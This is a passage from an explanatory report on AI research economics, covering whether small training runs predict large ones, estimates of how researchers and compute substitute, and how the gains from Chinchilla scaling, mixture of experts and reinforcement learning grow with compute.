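Some researchers think that most of the compute goes to deciding which ideas to use in a large model, a step that Barnett's catalogue leaves out. They accept that finding an idea and getting a first good result can take very little compute, but they regard results from small models as a poor guide to results from large ones. On this view, a laboratory that can't run tests near the size of its final run will keep bad ideas and drop good ones, and better researchers can't make up for the lack of compute.

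### How small runs can mislead

Alex Paino of the GPT-4.5 team warned about changes that do well in small runs and disappoint in large ones. A rule for allocating compute is a well-documented example. In 2020, researchers who had measured scaling laws in fairly small models recommended increasing the amount of training text more slowly than the Chinchilla rule of 2022 requires. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the two rules are about equally efficient at the sizes the 2020 researchers tested, but that the older one becomes less efficient than the newer one as runs grow. Later studies traced the mistake partly to the small size of the original experiments.

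The opposite error, dropping a method that would have worked in large runs, is harder to document, because a laboratory that drops an idea never learns that it would have worked. The Transformer beat the LSTM at every size that Gundlach and colleagues measured, so it is not an example. Besides reasoning training, Epoch AI suggests reinforcement learning from human feedback as an example, which rewards a model for answers that people prefer. Both would probably have been wasted on GPT-2 but probably matter a great deal in models the size of GPT-4 or GPT-5.

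Avoiding these errors costs more the nearer a test has to be to the frontier. One per cent of a $10^{26}$ FLOP run is $10^{24}$ FLOP. If a chip does $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second and rents for $1.50 to $3 an hour, the range that Epoch AI assumes, such a test costs $1 million to $2 million. A test at 0.1 per cent costs a tenth as much. A large company can pay for hundreds of tests of either size, but a university might afford one or two of the smaller ones, and a fair comparison between two methods usually takes several runs.

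### What the GPT-4.5 team reported

Paino and two colleagues described their precautions in a talk that OpenAI published in 2025. Parts of the talk appear in Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of machine-made notes, and in *GPT 4.5*, a page of annotated quotations. Work began about a year before the training run. The team introduced changes in a planned order, used scaling studies to check that the benefits lasted, and made "a number of very large de-risking runs", which are rehearsals for the final one. The team was still surprised by how differently parts of the design scaled, and some changes they made partway through the final run helped more than expected.

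The size of the run caused other problems. No single cluster had enough chips, so the team had to train across several, and the new hardware failed often at first. The run also crashed once every hundred to thousand steps. When the team voted on the likely cause, the correct one got the fewest votes. It was a bug in a simple summation function in PyTorch, the open-source library most developers use to build neural networks. GPT-4.5's training used a part of the function's code that most people never reach. Fixing the bug also fixed several others that had seemed unrelated.

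Epoch AI estimates that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for three to five and a half months. If the chance of the crash rose in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 100 chips would have crashed this way at most once every 40,000 steps, and nobody would have noticed.

These faults are good evidence that a developer has to rehearse a large run at large scale. They are weaker evidence that a new method has to be tested at that scale, because a faulty summation crashes a run whether the design is good or bad. The surprise about scaling is more relevant to methods, since one of the best-equipped laboratories in the world had spent a year trying to avoid it.

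Some of the team's remarks point the other way. One speaker said compute no longer limited the best models OpenAI could produce, and data had become the tighter limit in some respects. The team also said retraining a model like GPT-4 had become much easier, which suggests much of the difficulty comes from being first to train a model of a given size.

### Researchers and compute as inputs

Economists have a standard way to measure how far one input can replace another. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, applied it to AI research. They wanted to know whether AI systems that do research could speed up progress without any new hardware, but the same measurement applies to a laboratory with many good researchers and few chips. They write progress as

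$$\dot{A} = \theta A^{\phi} F(K, H)^{\lambda}$$

where $A$ is the quality of a laboratory's algorithms, $\dot{A}$ is how fast it improves, and $\theta$ is a constant. The exponent $\phi$ sets whether improvements get easier or harder to find as the algorithms get better. The exponent $\lambda$, which is at most 1, allows for the waste when many people work at once. The function $F$ combines research compute $K$ and labour $H$ into a single amount of research effort.

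How labour and compute combine depends on the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, which measures how much a laboratory changes its mix of inputs when their relative prices change. If wages rise by 10 per cent relative to the price of compute, a laboratory with an elasticity of 2 will use about 21 per cent more compute per employee, while one with an elasticity of 0 will keep the same mix. The inputs are substitutes when $\sigma$ is above 1, like gas and electricity for heating a house, and complements when it is below 1, like lorries and drivers. If a firm keeps hiring drivers without buying lorries, each new driver adds less, and its deliveries can't rise past a ceiling.

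In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson calculated how high that ceiling would be for AI research. He held compute fixed, let labour grow without limit and gave both inputs equal weight.

| Elasticity of substitution | Fastest possible research, relative to today |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (no gain) |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 4 |
| 0.83 | 32 |
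| 0.91 | 1,024 |
| 1 or more | No ceiling |

Researchers at Epoch AI, who raised the bottleneck objection, cited a study of American manufacturing that put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at 0.7. At that value, research could go at most five or six times as fast as it does today.

But raw compute may be the wrong input to count. If a laboratory has a hundred times as much research compute and its final runs have also grown a hundredfold, it can afford no more full-size tests than before. Whitfill and Wu therefore built another version of the model, in which labour combines with the number of near-frontier experiments,

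$$E = x\,\frac{K}{T}$$

where $T$ is the compute of the final training run. The factor $x$ gives credit for learning from smaller tests. If results at a thousandth of the frontier size reliably predict results at full size, $x$ is 1,000. Better algorithms do not raise $E$, because they make the experiments and the final run more efficient in the same proportion.

### Two estimates that disagree

Whitfill and Wu collected 27 firm-years of data (one firm-year is one company in one year) from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They took headcounts from a commercial database that doesn't separate researchers from other staff. Wages came from company accounts where these existed and otherwise from sources such as job adverts and salary websites, and compute prices came from chip rental rates. If each company buys the cheapest mix of inputs for the research it wants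 to do, then

$$\ln\frac{K}{H} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{r} + \text{constant}$$

where $w$ is the wage and $r$ the price of compute. The elasticity is the slope of this line. In the frontier-experiments model the equation has an extra term for $T$. The two models gave opposite answers:

| Data used | Elasticity with raw compute | Elasticity with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 firm-years | 2.58 | −0.10 |
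| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated another way | 0.89 | −0.13 |

With raw compute, chips and researchers are strong substitutes. With near-frontier experiments, they are such strict complements that extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments. (An elasticity can't be negative in theory, but −0.10 is well within the margin of error of zero.)

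The disagreement comes from changes in prices. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their money on it, as they would if it could replace researchers. But the cost of a single frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages. Companies that spend a growing share of their budgets on an input that is getting more expensive probably can't do without it.

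Whitfill and Wu have limited confidence in either result. The raw-compute model has better data, but if it were correct, adding $T$ to the equation should not have changed the estimate, and the estimate changed completely. The raw-compute result is also less stable. It drops to 0.89, below the dividing line of 1, when they calculate compute prices differently. From 2020 onwards the estimate is 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, so the data can't rule out a value of 1 or less.

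The weakest assumption concerns research compute, which almost no company discloses. The news site The Information reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, so Whitfill and Wu set research compute at one third of training compute for every company in every year. In the frontier-experiments model, this implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong for that reason.

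Assuming that research compute is always $T/3$ also means that the estimated elasticity reflects only headcount. The left-hand side of the equation becomes $\ln T - \ln 3 - \ln H$, and $\ln T$ also appears on the right-hand side of the frontier-experiments equation, so it cancels out. The estimate of −0.10 means that, within a company and at a given level of training compute, headcount was about 1 per cent higher when labour was 10 per cent more expensive relative to compute. This is very indirect evidence about whether researchers need large experiments.

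### How laboratories divide their compute

Denain and Wu (2026) later produced better figures in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, which compares three companies' spending on research and development compute with the estimated cost of the final runs behind their released models. Two of the companies, the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, had disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

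| Company | R&D compute spending over about a year | Share spent on final runs | Other R&D compute per dollar of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |

The one-third assumption would put 33 cents in the last column. The gap is so large mainly because OpenAI's reported figure for "training" compute seems to cover far more than the runs that became products. Epoch AI could not find out how OpenAI separates training from research, so it added the two together and counted only the final runs of released models, which came to about $500 million. The middle of its ranges for GPT-4.5 is about $390 million, so that model alone probably accounted for most of the $500 million.

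The new figures do not overturn either elasticity. If the true ratio were 9.4 instead of one third in every firm-year, the constant would change but the slope would not. The estimates would change only if the ratio drifted over time, and Denain and Wu have a single period for each company, so their data cannot show whether it did. Their figures are also in dollars. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, because of debugging, failed jobs and waiting, so the split in FLOP is probably less lopsided.

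The split shows that these companies think exploration is worth several times the cost of the final run, but not how large their experiments are. The other 90 per cent at OpenAI includes synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models, as well as tests of new methods. Most of that money must have gone on tests far larger than $10^{19}$ FLOP or on other work. At about $20 for a run of that size, $4.5 billion would pay for some 225 million runs, or over 600,000 a day.

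A company behind the frontier might skip part of this cost by learning which ideas succeed from published work, rumours or a leader's outputs. Denain and Wu therefore expected such companies to spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits that expectation, but Z.ai does not. MiniMax's share also falls to about 12 per cent without its video models, which account for much of its training compute.

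### Forethought's reply to the bottleneck argument

Davidson thinks that compute will probably hold back automated research only at a late stage, partly because the estimates from manufacturing come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, while automated research could raise it by several orders of magnitude. Economists also tend to find higher elasticities over longer periods, perhaps because firms need time to reorganise production around whichever input has become plentiful. Davidson also considers the ceilings in the table implausibly low. With unlimited excellent researchers, a laboratory could design better experiments, stop bad ones early and improve every part of its software, and Davidson doubts that the total speed-up would be less than tenfold.

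The argument most relevant to near-frontier testing is that researchers need compute only to run experiments. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. By Whitfill and Wu's reasoning about $E$, this argument fails if the laboratory keeps making its final run as large as it can, because the frontier then moves as fast as the experiments improve. Davidson answers that researchers may be able to draw conclusions from tests that are an ever smaller fraction of the final run. In that case, $x$, which Whitfill and Wu treat as fixed, would grow over time. The dispute therefore depends more on how well small runs predict large ones than on the elasticity.

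Davidson also points out that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell sharply over the ten years to 2025. If such experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but Davidson sees no sign that it did.

This is a good argument against the strict complements that Whitfill and Wu's estimate of −0.10 implies, but it relies on measured progress reflecting the rate of discovery. If growing budgets kept raising the Transformer's measured gain, as Gundlach and colleagues think, discovery could have slowed considerably in those years without showing up in the measurements. The number of researchers also rose quickly, and the extra labour may have hidden the effect of scarcer experiments. That would still be substitution of labour for experiments, but it would be much more expensive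 than if experiments had never mattered.

The scarcity may have eased since. OpenAI used to train each new generation of GPT with about 100 times more compute than the last, but Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 broke the pattern. OpenAI's total compute spending, which includes serving users, went from about $7 billion in 2024 to a planned $50 billion in 2026, according to Epoch AI's approximate figures. When a lab's compute budget grows faster than its largest training run, it can afford more tests near full size.

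The two sides' forecasts are closer than their arguments suggest. Davidson gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance of a 100,000-fold gain in effective compute within a year without more hardware. In Epoch AI's survey, Anson Ho, who leans towards the view that compute is a strong bottleneck, gives about 15 per cent for much the same event.

### Whether plentiful AI labour has sped up research

AI systems that write code and run experiments add a great deal of research labour in a short time, which offers a new test of whether experiments are the real limit on progress. If they are, progress should speed up much less than labour grows.

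Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimated how much AI would have to raise research productivity for AI progress to keep accelerating with no growth in human staff or compute. They measured ability on Epoch AI's capabilities index, where a gain of one point takes about 15 per cent more effective compute. They assumed that 1 per cent more research effort makes algorithms about 1 per cent more efficient, because both have roughly tripled each year. Each one-point gain must therefore raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent for progress to keep accelerating. Using reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimated that the actual increase has been about 9 per cent per point since coding agents appeared, and is rising.

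The 9 per cent is a rough figure. In a survey, technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic reported a roughly fourfold gain for one of its 2026 models, and another report found that engineers were merging about eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. None of these measures the speed of research directly. An engineer who writes code four times as fast still has to wait for a training run to finish, so the gain in discoveries could be much smaller. Cunningham and colleagues also note that AI systems now beat people given 8 to 40 hours on optimisation problems, but often fail at complex debugging, which took up much of the GPT-4.5 team's effort.

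AI labour also uses compute. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute that runs its own coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. With a fixed stock of chips, using more of them to run coding models leaves fewer for experiments. The growth roughly coincides with the faster fall in OpenAI's loss record that Cotra and Denain dated to early 2026, as one would expect if labour can replace compute. But larger pretraining runs could also explain it.

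Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, now call the 2025 elasticity estimates inconclusive. They add that nobody knows whether the need for experimental compute grows with the size of the final run, the point on which the two models differ. Economists who model automated research sometimes leave the issue out. For example, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) considers only how AI replaces human thinking and leaves experimental compute to later work.

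The direct test is to give research teams random amounts of labour and compute and measure how much each achieves. Cunningham and colleagues propose this but expect it to be expensive, and suggest replacing human labour with AI labour to make it cheaper. Ho would also like to see ablations at larger scale and a study of what happens to progress when researchers are short of compute.

The cheapest test Cunningham and colleagues propose is a survey asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. If managers expected little from either increase alone but a lot from the two together, that would suggest that researchers and compute are complements. If they expected nearly as much from doubling the researchers as from doubling both, a laboratory short of chips could make up for the shortage by hiring more researchers.

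## Whether Chinchilla scaling, mixture of experts and reinforcement learning gain more with scale

Researchers have proposed three methods besides the Transformer whose advantage grows with compute: Chinchilla scaling, which in 2022 corrected how developers divide compute between model size and training text; mixture of experts; and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. If the Transformer were the only such method, a laboratory that could test ideas only in small runs would have missed little since 2017. The evidence for Chinchilla scaling is good. For mixture of experts, there is good evidence that the advantage grows with compute but poor evidence of how much, and for reinforcement learning there is little evidence.

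### Two rules for dividing compute

A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of any extra compute to enlarge the model, with parameters growing as $C^{0.73}$ and tokens as $C^{0.27}$, where $C$ is compute. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind recommended growing both as $C^{0.5}$. Their model Chinchilla, trained by this rule, beat larger models that had used similar compute.

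With 100 times as much compute, Kaplan's rule makes the model 29 times larger and the training text only 3.5 times larger, while the Chinchilla rule makes the model and the text each 10 times larger. Under Kaplan's rule, a run of $10^{18}$ FLOP trains on about 67 tokens per parameter and a run of $10^{23}$ FLOP trains on a third of a token per parameter, while the Chinchilla rule keeps the ratio at about 20.

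### Why Kaplan's small runs misled

In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian, Wortsman and colleagues traced the error with more than 900 training runs on models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. They first copied Kaplan's set-up, then corrected its faults one at a time. The copied set-up gave an exponent of 0.84 for model size on a web dataset, close to the 0.88 that Kaplan's team had found before adjusting it to 0.73.

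| Set-up, with each correction added to the last | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's | 0.84 |
| Count the compute of the last layer | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warmup | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 |
| Drop the decay and tune the optimiser for each model size | 0.50 |

The last layer scores every token in the vocabulary as a possible next token. Its size grows in proportion to the model's width, while the rest of the model grows roughly as the cube of the width, so its share of the model shrinks as the width grows. Leaving it out understated the compute by about 10 per cent for the larger models and 90 per cent for the smallest.

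Warmup is the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises to its full value. Kaplan's team used the same warmup for every model, about 1.6 billion tokens, which was more text than some of the small models should have trained on in total. These models needed extra text to get through the warmup. As a result, the best amount of text seemed to grow very slowly with compute and the best model size very quickly. Each update also used about 524,000 tokens, which left the smallest models with only a few hundred updates.

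Hoffmann's team had suspected the learning-rate decay, but correcting it moved the exponent by only 0.03.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached much the same conclusion mostly by algebra. Kaplan's team had left out the embedding parameters, which represent each token in the vocabulary. Pearce and Song estimated that a model with 10 million other parameters has about 10 million embedding parameters, while a model with 1 billion has only about 47 million. Between those sizes, the count without embeddings grows 100-fold but the full count grows only 52-fold, so a curve fitted to the smaller count is too steep. They took the formula that Hoffmann's team had fitted, left out the embeddings as Kaplan had, and got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78 over Kaplan's range of model sizes. When they trained five tiny models as a check, the exponent was 0.49 with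 all parameters counted and 0.74 without the embeddings.

Pearce and Song think the counting explains most of the error, but in the table above it accounts for less than half. The estimates differ partly because Pearce and Song were explaining the adjusted 0.73, while Porian's group was explaining the original 0.88.

Porian and colleagues point out that all these faults matter less as runs grow. The last layer's share of the compute becomes negligible, a fixed warmup becomes short relative to the run, and the results depend less on exact settings. For small models, Kaplan's team had used settings and a way of counting compute that suit only large ones.

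But carefully tuned small runs would have been enough to find the right rule. Porian's tuned experiment used at most about $2.6 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP per run, yet it predicted the best model size at Chinchilla's compute budget, which was about 23,000 times larger, to within 15 per cent. The runs took $1.5 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP and the tuning another $2 \times 10^{20}$. Together they used about one three-hundredth of the compute that Barnett's catalogue lists for DeepMind's original work. However, Porian's group knew the right answer in advance, and a team in 2020 would have had less reason to suspect its warmup.

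### How the gain from the Chinchilla rule grows

Gundlach and colleagues worked out the compute-equivalent gain of the Chinchilla rule over Kaplan's. They started from the formula that Hoffmann's team had fitted for loss:

$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

Kaplan's rule, converted to the same units, sets $N = 3.6 \times 10^{-6}\,C^{0.73}$ and $D = 4.6 \times 10^{4}\,C^{0.27}$. Substituting these gives the excess loss, $\Delta$, that a developer following Kaplan's rule would reach with compute $C$:

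$$\Delta(C) = 28738\,C^{-0.2482} + 20.34\,C^{-0.0756}$$

The first term is the excess loss from the model being too small, and the second is the excess loss from having too little text. With the best split, reaching an excess loss of $\Delta$ takes $5.4 \times 10^{19}/\Delta^{6.51}$ FLOP. Dividing $C$ by that amount gives the gain:

$$f(C) = \frac{C \cdot \Delta(C)^{6.51}}{5.4 \times 10^{19}}$$

At $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, the level that Gundlach and colleagues use for 2023, Kaplan's rule gives a model of 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens. The limited number of parameters then adds 0.09 to the excess loss $\Delta$, and the limited amount of text adds 0.43. The split that minimises $\Delta$ is about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens, which lowers the total from 0.53 to 0.43. This 18 per cent reduction is equivalent to using 3.7 times the compute.

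| Compute (FLOP) | Tokens per parameter under Kaplan's rule | Gain from switching |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{16}$ | 560 | 2.6 |
| $10^{18}$ | 67 | 1.1 |
| $10^{20}$ | 8 | 1.2 |
| $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ | 0.9 | 3.7 |
| $10^{23}$ | 0.3 | 7.3 |

The gain is smallest, about 1.01, at around $10^{19}$ FLOP, where the two rules recommend similar splits. It rises on both sides because Kaplan's rule gives small models too much text and large models too little. A developer working between $10^{18}$ and $10^{20}$ FLOP would have gained almost nothing from the correction.

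Gundlach and colleagues also give a shortcut for large runs, $6.13 \times 10^{-12}\,C^{0.508}$, which drops the first term of $\Delta$. It is far too low at the sizes in the table. At $10^{23}$ FLOP it gives 3.0 instead of 7.3, because the dropped term is 13 per cent of the excess loss and raising the excess loss to the power 6.5 turns that into a factor of 2.5. At $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP the shortcut gives about 1.05.

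Independent teams have reproduced the Chinchilla exponent, so there is good evidence that the gain grows at large scale. How much real developers gained is less certain, because the calculation assumes that they followed Kaplan's rule exactly. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that for many models nobody knows what rule the developers used. Kaplan's work influenced the size of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. At the same compute, Kaplan's rule would have called for roughly 510 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. The formula gives a gain of about 11 over Kaplan's rule, but only about 3 over GPT-3's actual split.

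### How mixture of experts works

Each layer of a Transformer has an attention step and a feed-forward step, and the feed-forward step holds most of the parameters and takes most of the compute. Mixture of experts replaces the feed-forward step with many feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router. The router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. The model can then have many times more parameters with almost no extra compute per token. In a dense model, every token uses every parameter.

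One example is Ling-mini-beta, a mixture-of-experts model in *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Chinese company Ant Group. The model has 17.5 billion parameters but uses only 0.85 billion for any one token. Its router picks 12 of 384 experts for each token, and another expert processes every token.

Developers can also split experts into smaller ones and send each token to more of them, keeping compute per token about the same. A router that picks one expert out of 64 has 64 possible routes for each token. If each expert is split into eight and the router picks 8 out of 512, there are about $10^{17}$ routes, so the model can match parameters to tokens much more finely. Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024) call the degree of splitting "granularity" in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, and DeepSeek's models use a similar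 design. Using very small experts adds computation because the router has to score every one. In one of Krajewski's tests, splitting each expert into eight gave the best loss for a given training time, and splitting into 16 did worse.

### Why estimates of the gain differ

Gundlach and colleagues assumed, based on earlier published comparisons, that mixture of experts reduces training compute by a factor of 2 at every size. Krajewski and colleagues estimated that a mixture-of-experts model trained with $10^{20}$ FLOP matches a dense model trained with 20 times as much, and that the saving exceeds 40-fold above $10^{25}$ FLOP. Tian and colleagues estimated that the saving is more than 7-fold at $10^{22}$ FLOP and also grows with compute.

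An influential 2022 study by Aidan Clark and colleagues at DeepMind had concluded instead that mixture of experts loses its advantage once models are large enough. They had trained every model on the same 130 billion tokens. With a fixed amount of text, larger dense and mixture-of-experts models both end up undertrained, but mixture-of-experts models are affected more because each expert sees only a fraction of the tokens (about 3 per cent on average in Ling-mini-beta). Krajewski and colleagues found that if developers choose the amount of text separately for each kind of model, the advantage of mixture of experts grows with scale.

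Tian and colleagues measured how the best model size and amount of training data differ between dense and mixture-of-experts models. They count compute for the forward pass only, which is about a third of the usual total. With $10^{22}$ FLOP counted this way, the best dense model has roughly 28 billion parameters and trains on 180 billion tokens, or 6 to 7 tokens per parameter. The best mixture-of-experts model has roughly 15 billion parameters active for any one token and trains on 320 billion tokens, or about 21 per active parameter. A comparison that trains both kinds of model at the dense model's ratio therefore understates what mixture of experts can do, by an amount that can grow with scale.

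The comparison also depends on whether it accounts for memory. Ling-mini-beta has nearly three times as many total parameters as the 6.1-billion-parameter dense model that Tian's group trained for comparison, and all of Ling-mini-beta's parameters must stay in the chips' memory while it is in use. Li, Xuyang and colleagues (2025) held both total parameters and compute equal in *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource*. They trained nearly 200 models of about 2 billion parameters and more than 50 of about 7 billion.

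The mixture-of-experts models did best when each token used about 20 per cent of the parameters. At 2 billion parameters, one of these models beat a dense model trained with the same compute, $9.1 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP. Its loss was a little over halfway from that model's loss to that of a dense model trained with 1.8 times as much compute, which corresponds to a compute gain of about 1.4 times. At 7 billion parameters, a mixture-of-experts model beat a dense model trained with 1.9 times as much compute on 12 of 16 listed benchmarks.

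These mixture-of-experts models had trained on far more text than their dense counterparts, 4.6 times as much in the 2-billion-parameter case. Li's group then trained both kinds of model on the same text, with the mixture-of-experts models making several passes over it. The mixture-of-experts models still beat dense models trained with equal compute, but the 7-billion-parameter one lost on most of the same benchmarks to the dense model trained with 1.9 times the compute.

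| Study | What is equal | Gain over a dense model | Growth of the gain per tenfold increase in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Varies (earlier studies) | 2 at every size | None (assumed) |
| Krajewski and colleagues | Compute | 20 at $10^{20}$ FLOP | About 1.15-fold |
| Tian and colleagues | Compute | 7 at $10^{22}$ FLOP | About 1.26-fold |
| Li and colleagues | Compute and total parameters | About 1.4 at $9 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP | Not measured |

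The assumed factor of 2 is therefore reasonable for a developer limited by memory, but too low for one limited only by compute. It also fits the period Gundlach and colleagues studied, which ended in 2023, before fine-grained designs spread. If a factor of 7 had been available at their 2023 compute level, their total gain would have been about 12,000-fold instead of 3,360-fold.

### How firm the growth with scale is

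Tian's group fitted a formula to the gains from mixture of experts measured between $3 \times 10^{18}$ and $3 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP. If its logarithms are base 10 for compute and base 2 for granularity, which reproduces the group's figure of 7 for a model that activates about 3 per cent of its experts, the formula gives the same design a gain of about 2.9 at $10^{18}$ FLOP, 4.5 at $10^{20}$ and 18 at $10^{26}$. A researcher with modest compute could therefore find the gain in small runs and see that it grows. It grows much more slowly than the Transformer's gain over the LSTM, which rises about 1.9-fold for every tenfold increase in compute.

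For the large test, Tian's group trained Ling-mini-beta and the 6.1-billion-parameter dense model on the same trillion tokens. The dense model took more than seven times as much compute, but the final losses differed by less than 0.01, and Ling-mini-beta scored slightly higher on average across a set of benchmarks, 45.5 against 44.0. This supports the predicted size of the gain at one scale, but it cannot confirm that the gain grows with scale, because nobody repeated the comparison at a larger size.

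Krajewski et al.'s estimates are less certain. At six operations per active parameter per token, their largest runs took less than $10^{20}$ FLOP, so the 40-fold figure extrapolates across at least five orders of magnitude. Their fitted irreducible loss is 0.47, while most estimates for web text are between 1.7 and 2.0. For a mixture-of-experts run of $5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, their formula predicts a loss of 1.37, which is below the minimum those estimates imply for any model. Losses measured on different texts or with different tokenizers are not strictly comparable, but the gap is large enough to make predictions at that scale doubtful.

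Tian and colleagues also dispute the 20-fold figure at $10^{20}$ FLOP, where their formula gives less than 5-fold. They point out that Krajewski's group used the same training settings for every run, although the best settings change with compute. Krajewski's models also activated a smaller share of their experts, which raises the gain.

*Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) gives another reason for the spread. It compares five earlier scaling laws for these models, none of which covers total parameters, active parameters, amount of text, granularity and shared experts together. Each law holds some of these fixed, so their predictions differ partly because they describe different designs.

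All these figures are in FLOP. The saving in money is smaller, because mixture-of-experts models use chips less fully than dense models do, as their work is harder to spread evenly. Li's group trained dense models with extra compute partly to allow for this.

The evidence that the gain grows with scale is fairly good, since two groups found this independently once they trained each kind of model on the amount of text that suited it best. Estimates of the gain at frontier scale range from about 18 to more than 40, and all of them are extrapolations.

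### Whether reinforcement learning needs a minimum success rate

In reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks, a model writes several attempts at a problem and a program checks the answers. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) used 16 attempts per problem and compared each attempt's reward with the average of all 16. If every attempt fails, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem.

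How often this happens depends on how good the model already is. A model that solves a problem 10 per cent of the time has an 81 per cent chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. At a success rate of 1 per cent the chance is 15 per cent, and at 0.1 per cent it is 1.6 per cent. For hard problems, a tenfold drop in the success rate makes useful problems about ten times rarer, so learning the same amount takes about ten times as much compute.

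Forethought argues that reinforcement learning should help larger pretrained models more, because they succeed more often on the same problems. It adds that, in several studies, small models stop improving at a much lower level than large ones. A researcher can still give a small model easier problems, where it succeeds often enough to learn. The need for a minimum success rate therefore limits which problems a small model can learn from, but it doesn't stop a small laboratory from developing or comparing methods.

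One comparison suggests that larger models need less reinforcement learning. Khatri's group trained a dense model with 8 billion parameters and a much larger mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey first published in 2024 and since updated, reports that the larger model matched and then passed the smaller one with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. The two models differ in more than size, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of scale.

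### Recipes with different ceilings

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on a related question, whether the best training recipe changes as the compute for reinforcement learning grows. They measured the share of attempts that solved 1,000 mathematics problems held out from training, and fitted an S-shaped curve to it:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

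Here $R_0$ is the pass rate before reinforcement learning and $A$ is the pass rate the recipe approaches with unlimited compute. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half its total improvement, and $B$ sets the steepness of the curve. If two recipes differ only in $C_{\text{mid}}$, one needs a fixed multiple of the other's compute to reach any given pass rate, so the gain is scale-independent. If $B$ or $A$ differs, the gain changes with compute.

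Some mathematically minor choices in the recipe changed the ceiling. For example, the program that writes the attempts and the program that trains the model calculate slightly different probabilities because of rounding, and computing the last layer at higher precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Most other common adjustments changed how fast a model approached its ceiling.

A difference in ceilings can produce a very large gain. Suppose both versions start at a pass rate of 0.2 and have the same midpoint, with $B = 1$. These assumptions are invented, but the ceilings, 0.52 for the old version and 0.61 for the new one, are measured. When the old version has used $C_{\text{mid}}$ of compute, the new one matches its pass rate with about 1.6 times less compute. This gain rises to 3.8 when the old version has used $9\,C_{\text{mid}}$, and to 29 at $99\,C_{\text{mid}}$. No amount of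 compute brings the old version above 0.52, so the gain is infinite for pass rates above that.

Some methods that led at small compute budgets fell behind when Khatri's group extended the curves to larger ones. This is the clearest evidence that a small test can pick the wrong method in reinforcement learning. The group also found a way to avoid the mistake with less compute, by estimating the ceiling and steepness of each recipe's curve from the early part of its run. For their own recipe, ScaleRL, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and closely predicted the result at 100,000. The predictions worked for stable recipes, but some set-ups became unstable beyond about 4,000 GPU-hours.

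Spotting good methods early is still expensive. Khatri and colleagues left the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of their fits because the results were too erratic, and their comparisons of single components took 16,000 GPU-hours each. At $3 an hour, one such run costs about $48,000 and the whole study about $1.2 million. They say that without a reliable way to spot good methods early, the cost of large experiments shuts out most academic researchers.

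A 2026 study suggests that many researchers never see the ceilings. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-shaped curve with a simpler law in which the pass rate rises by a fixed amount for each multiplication of compute:

$$R(C) = R_0 + b \log(C/C_{\text{ref}})$$

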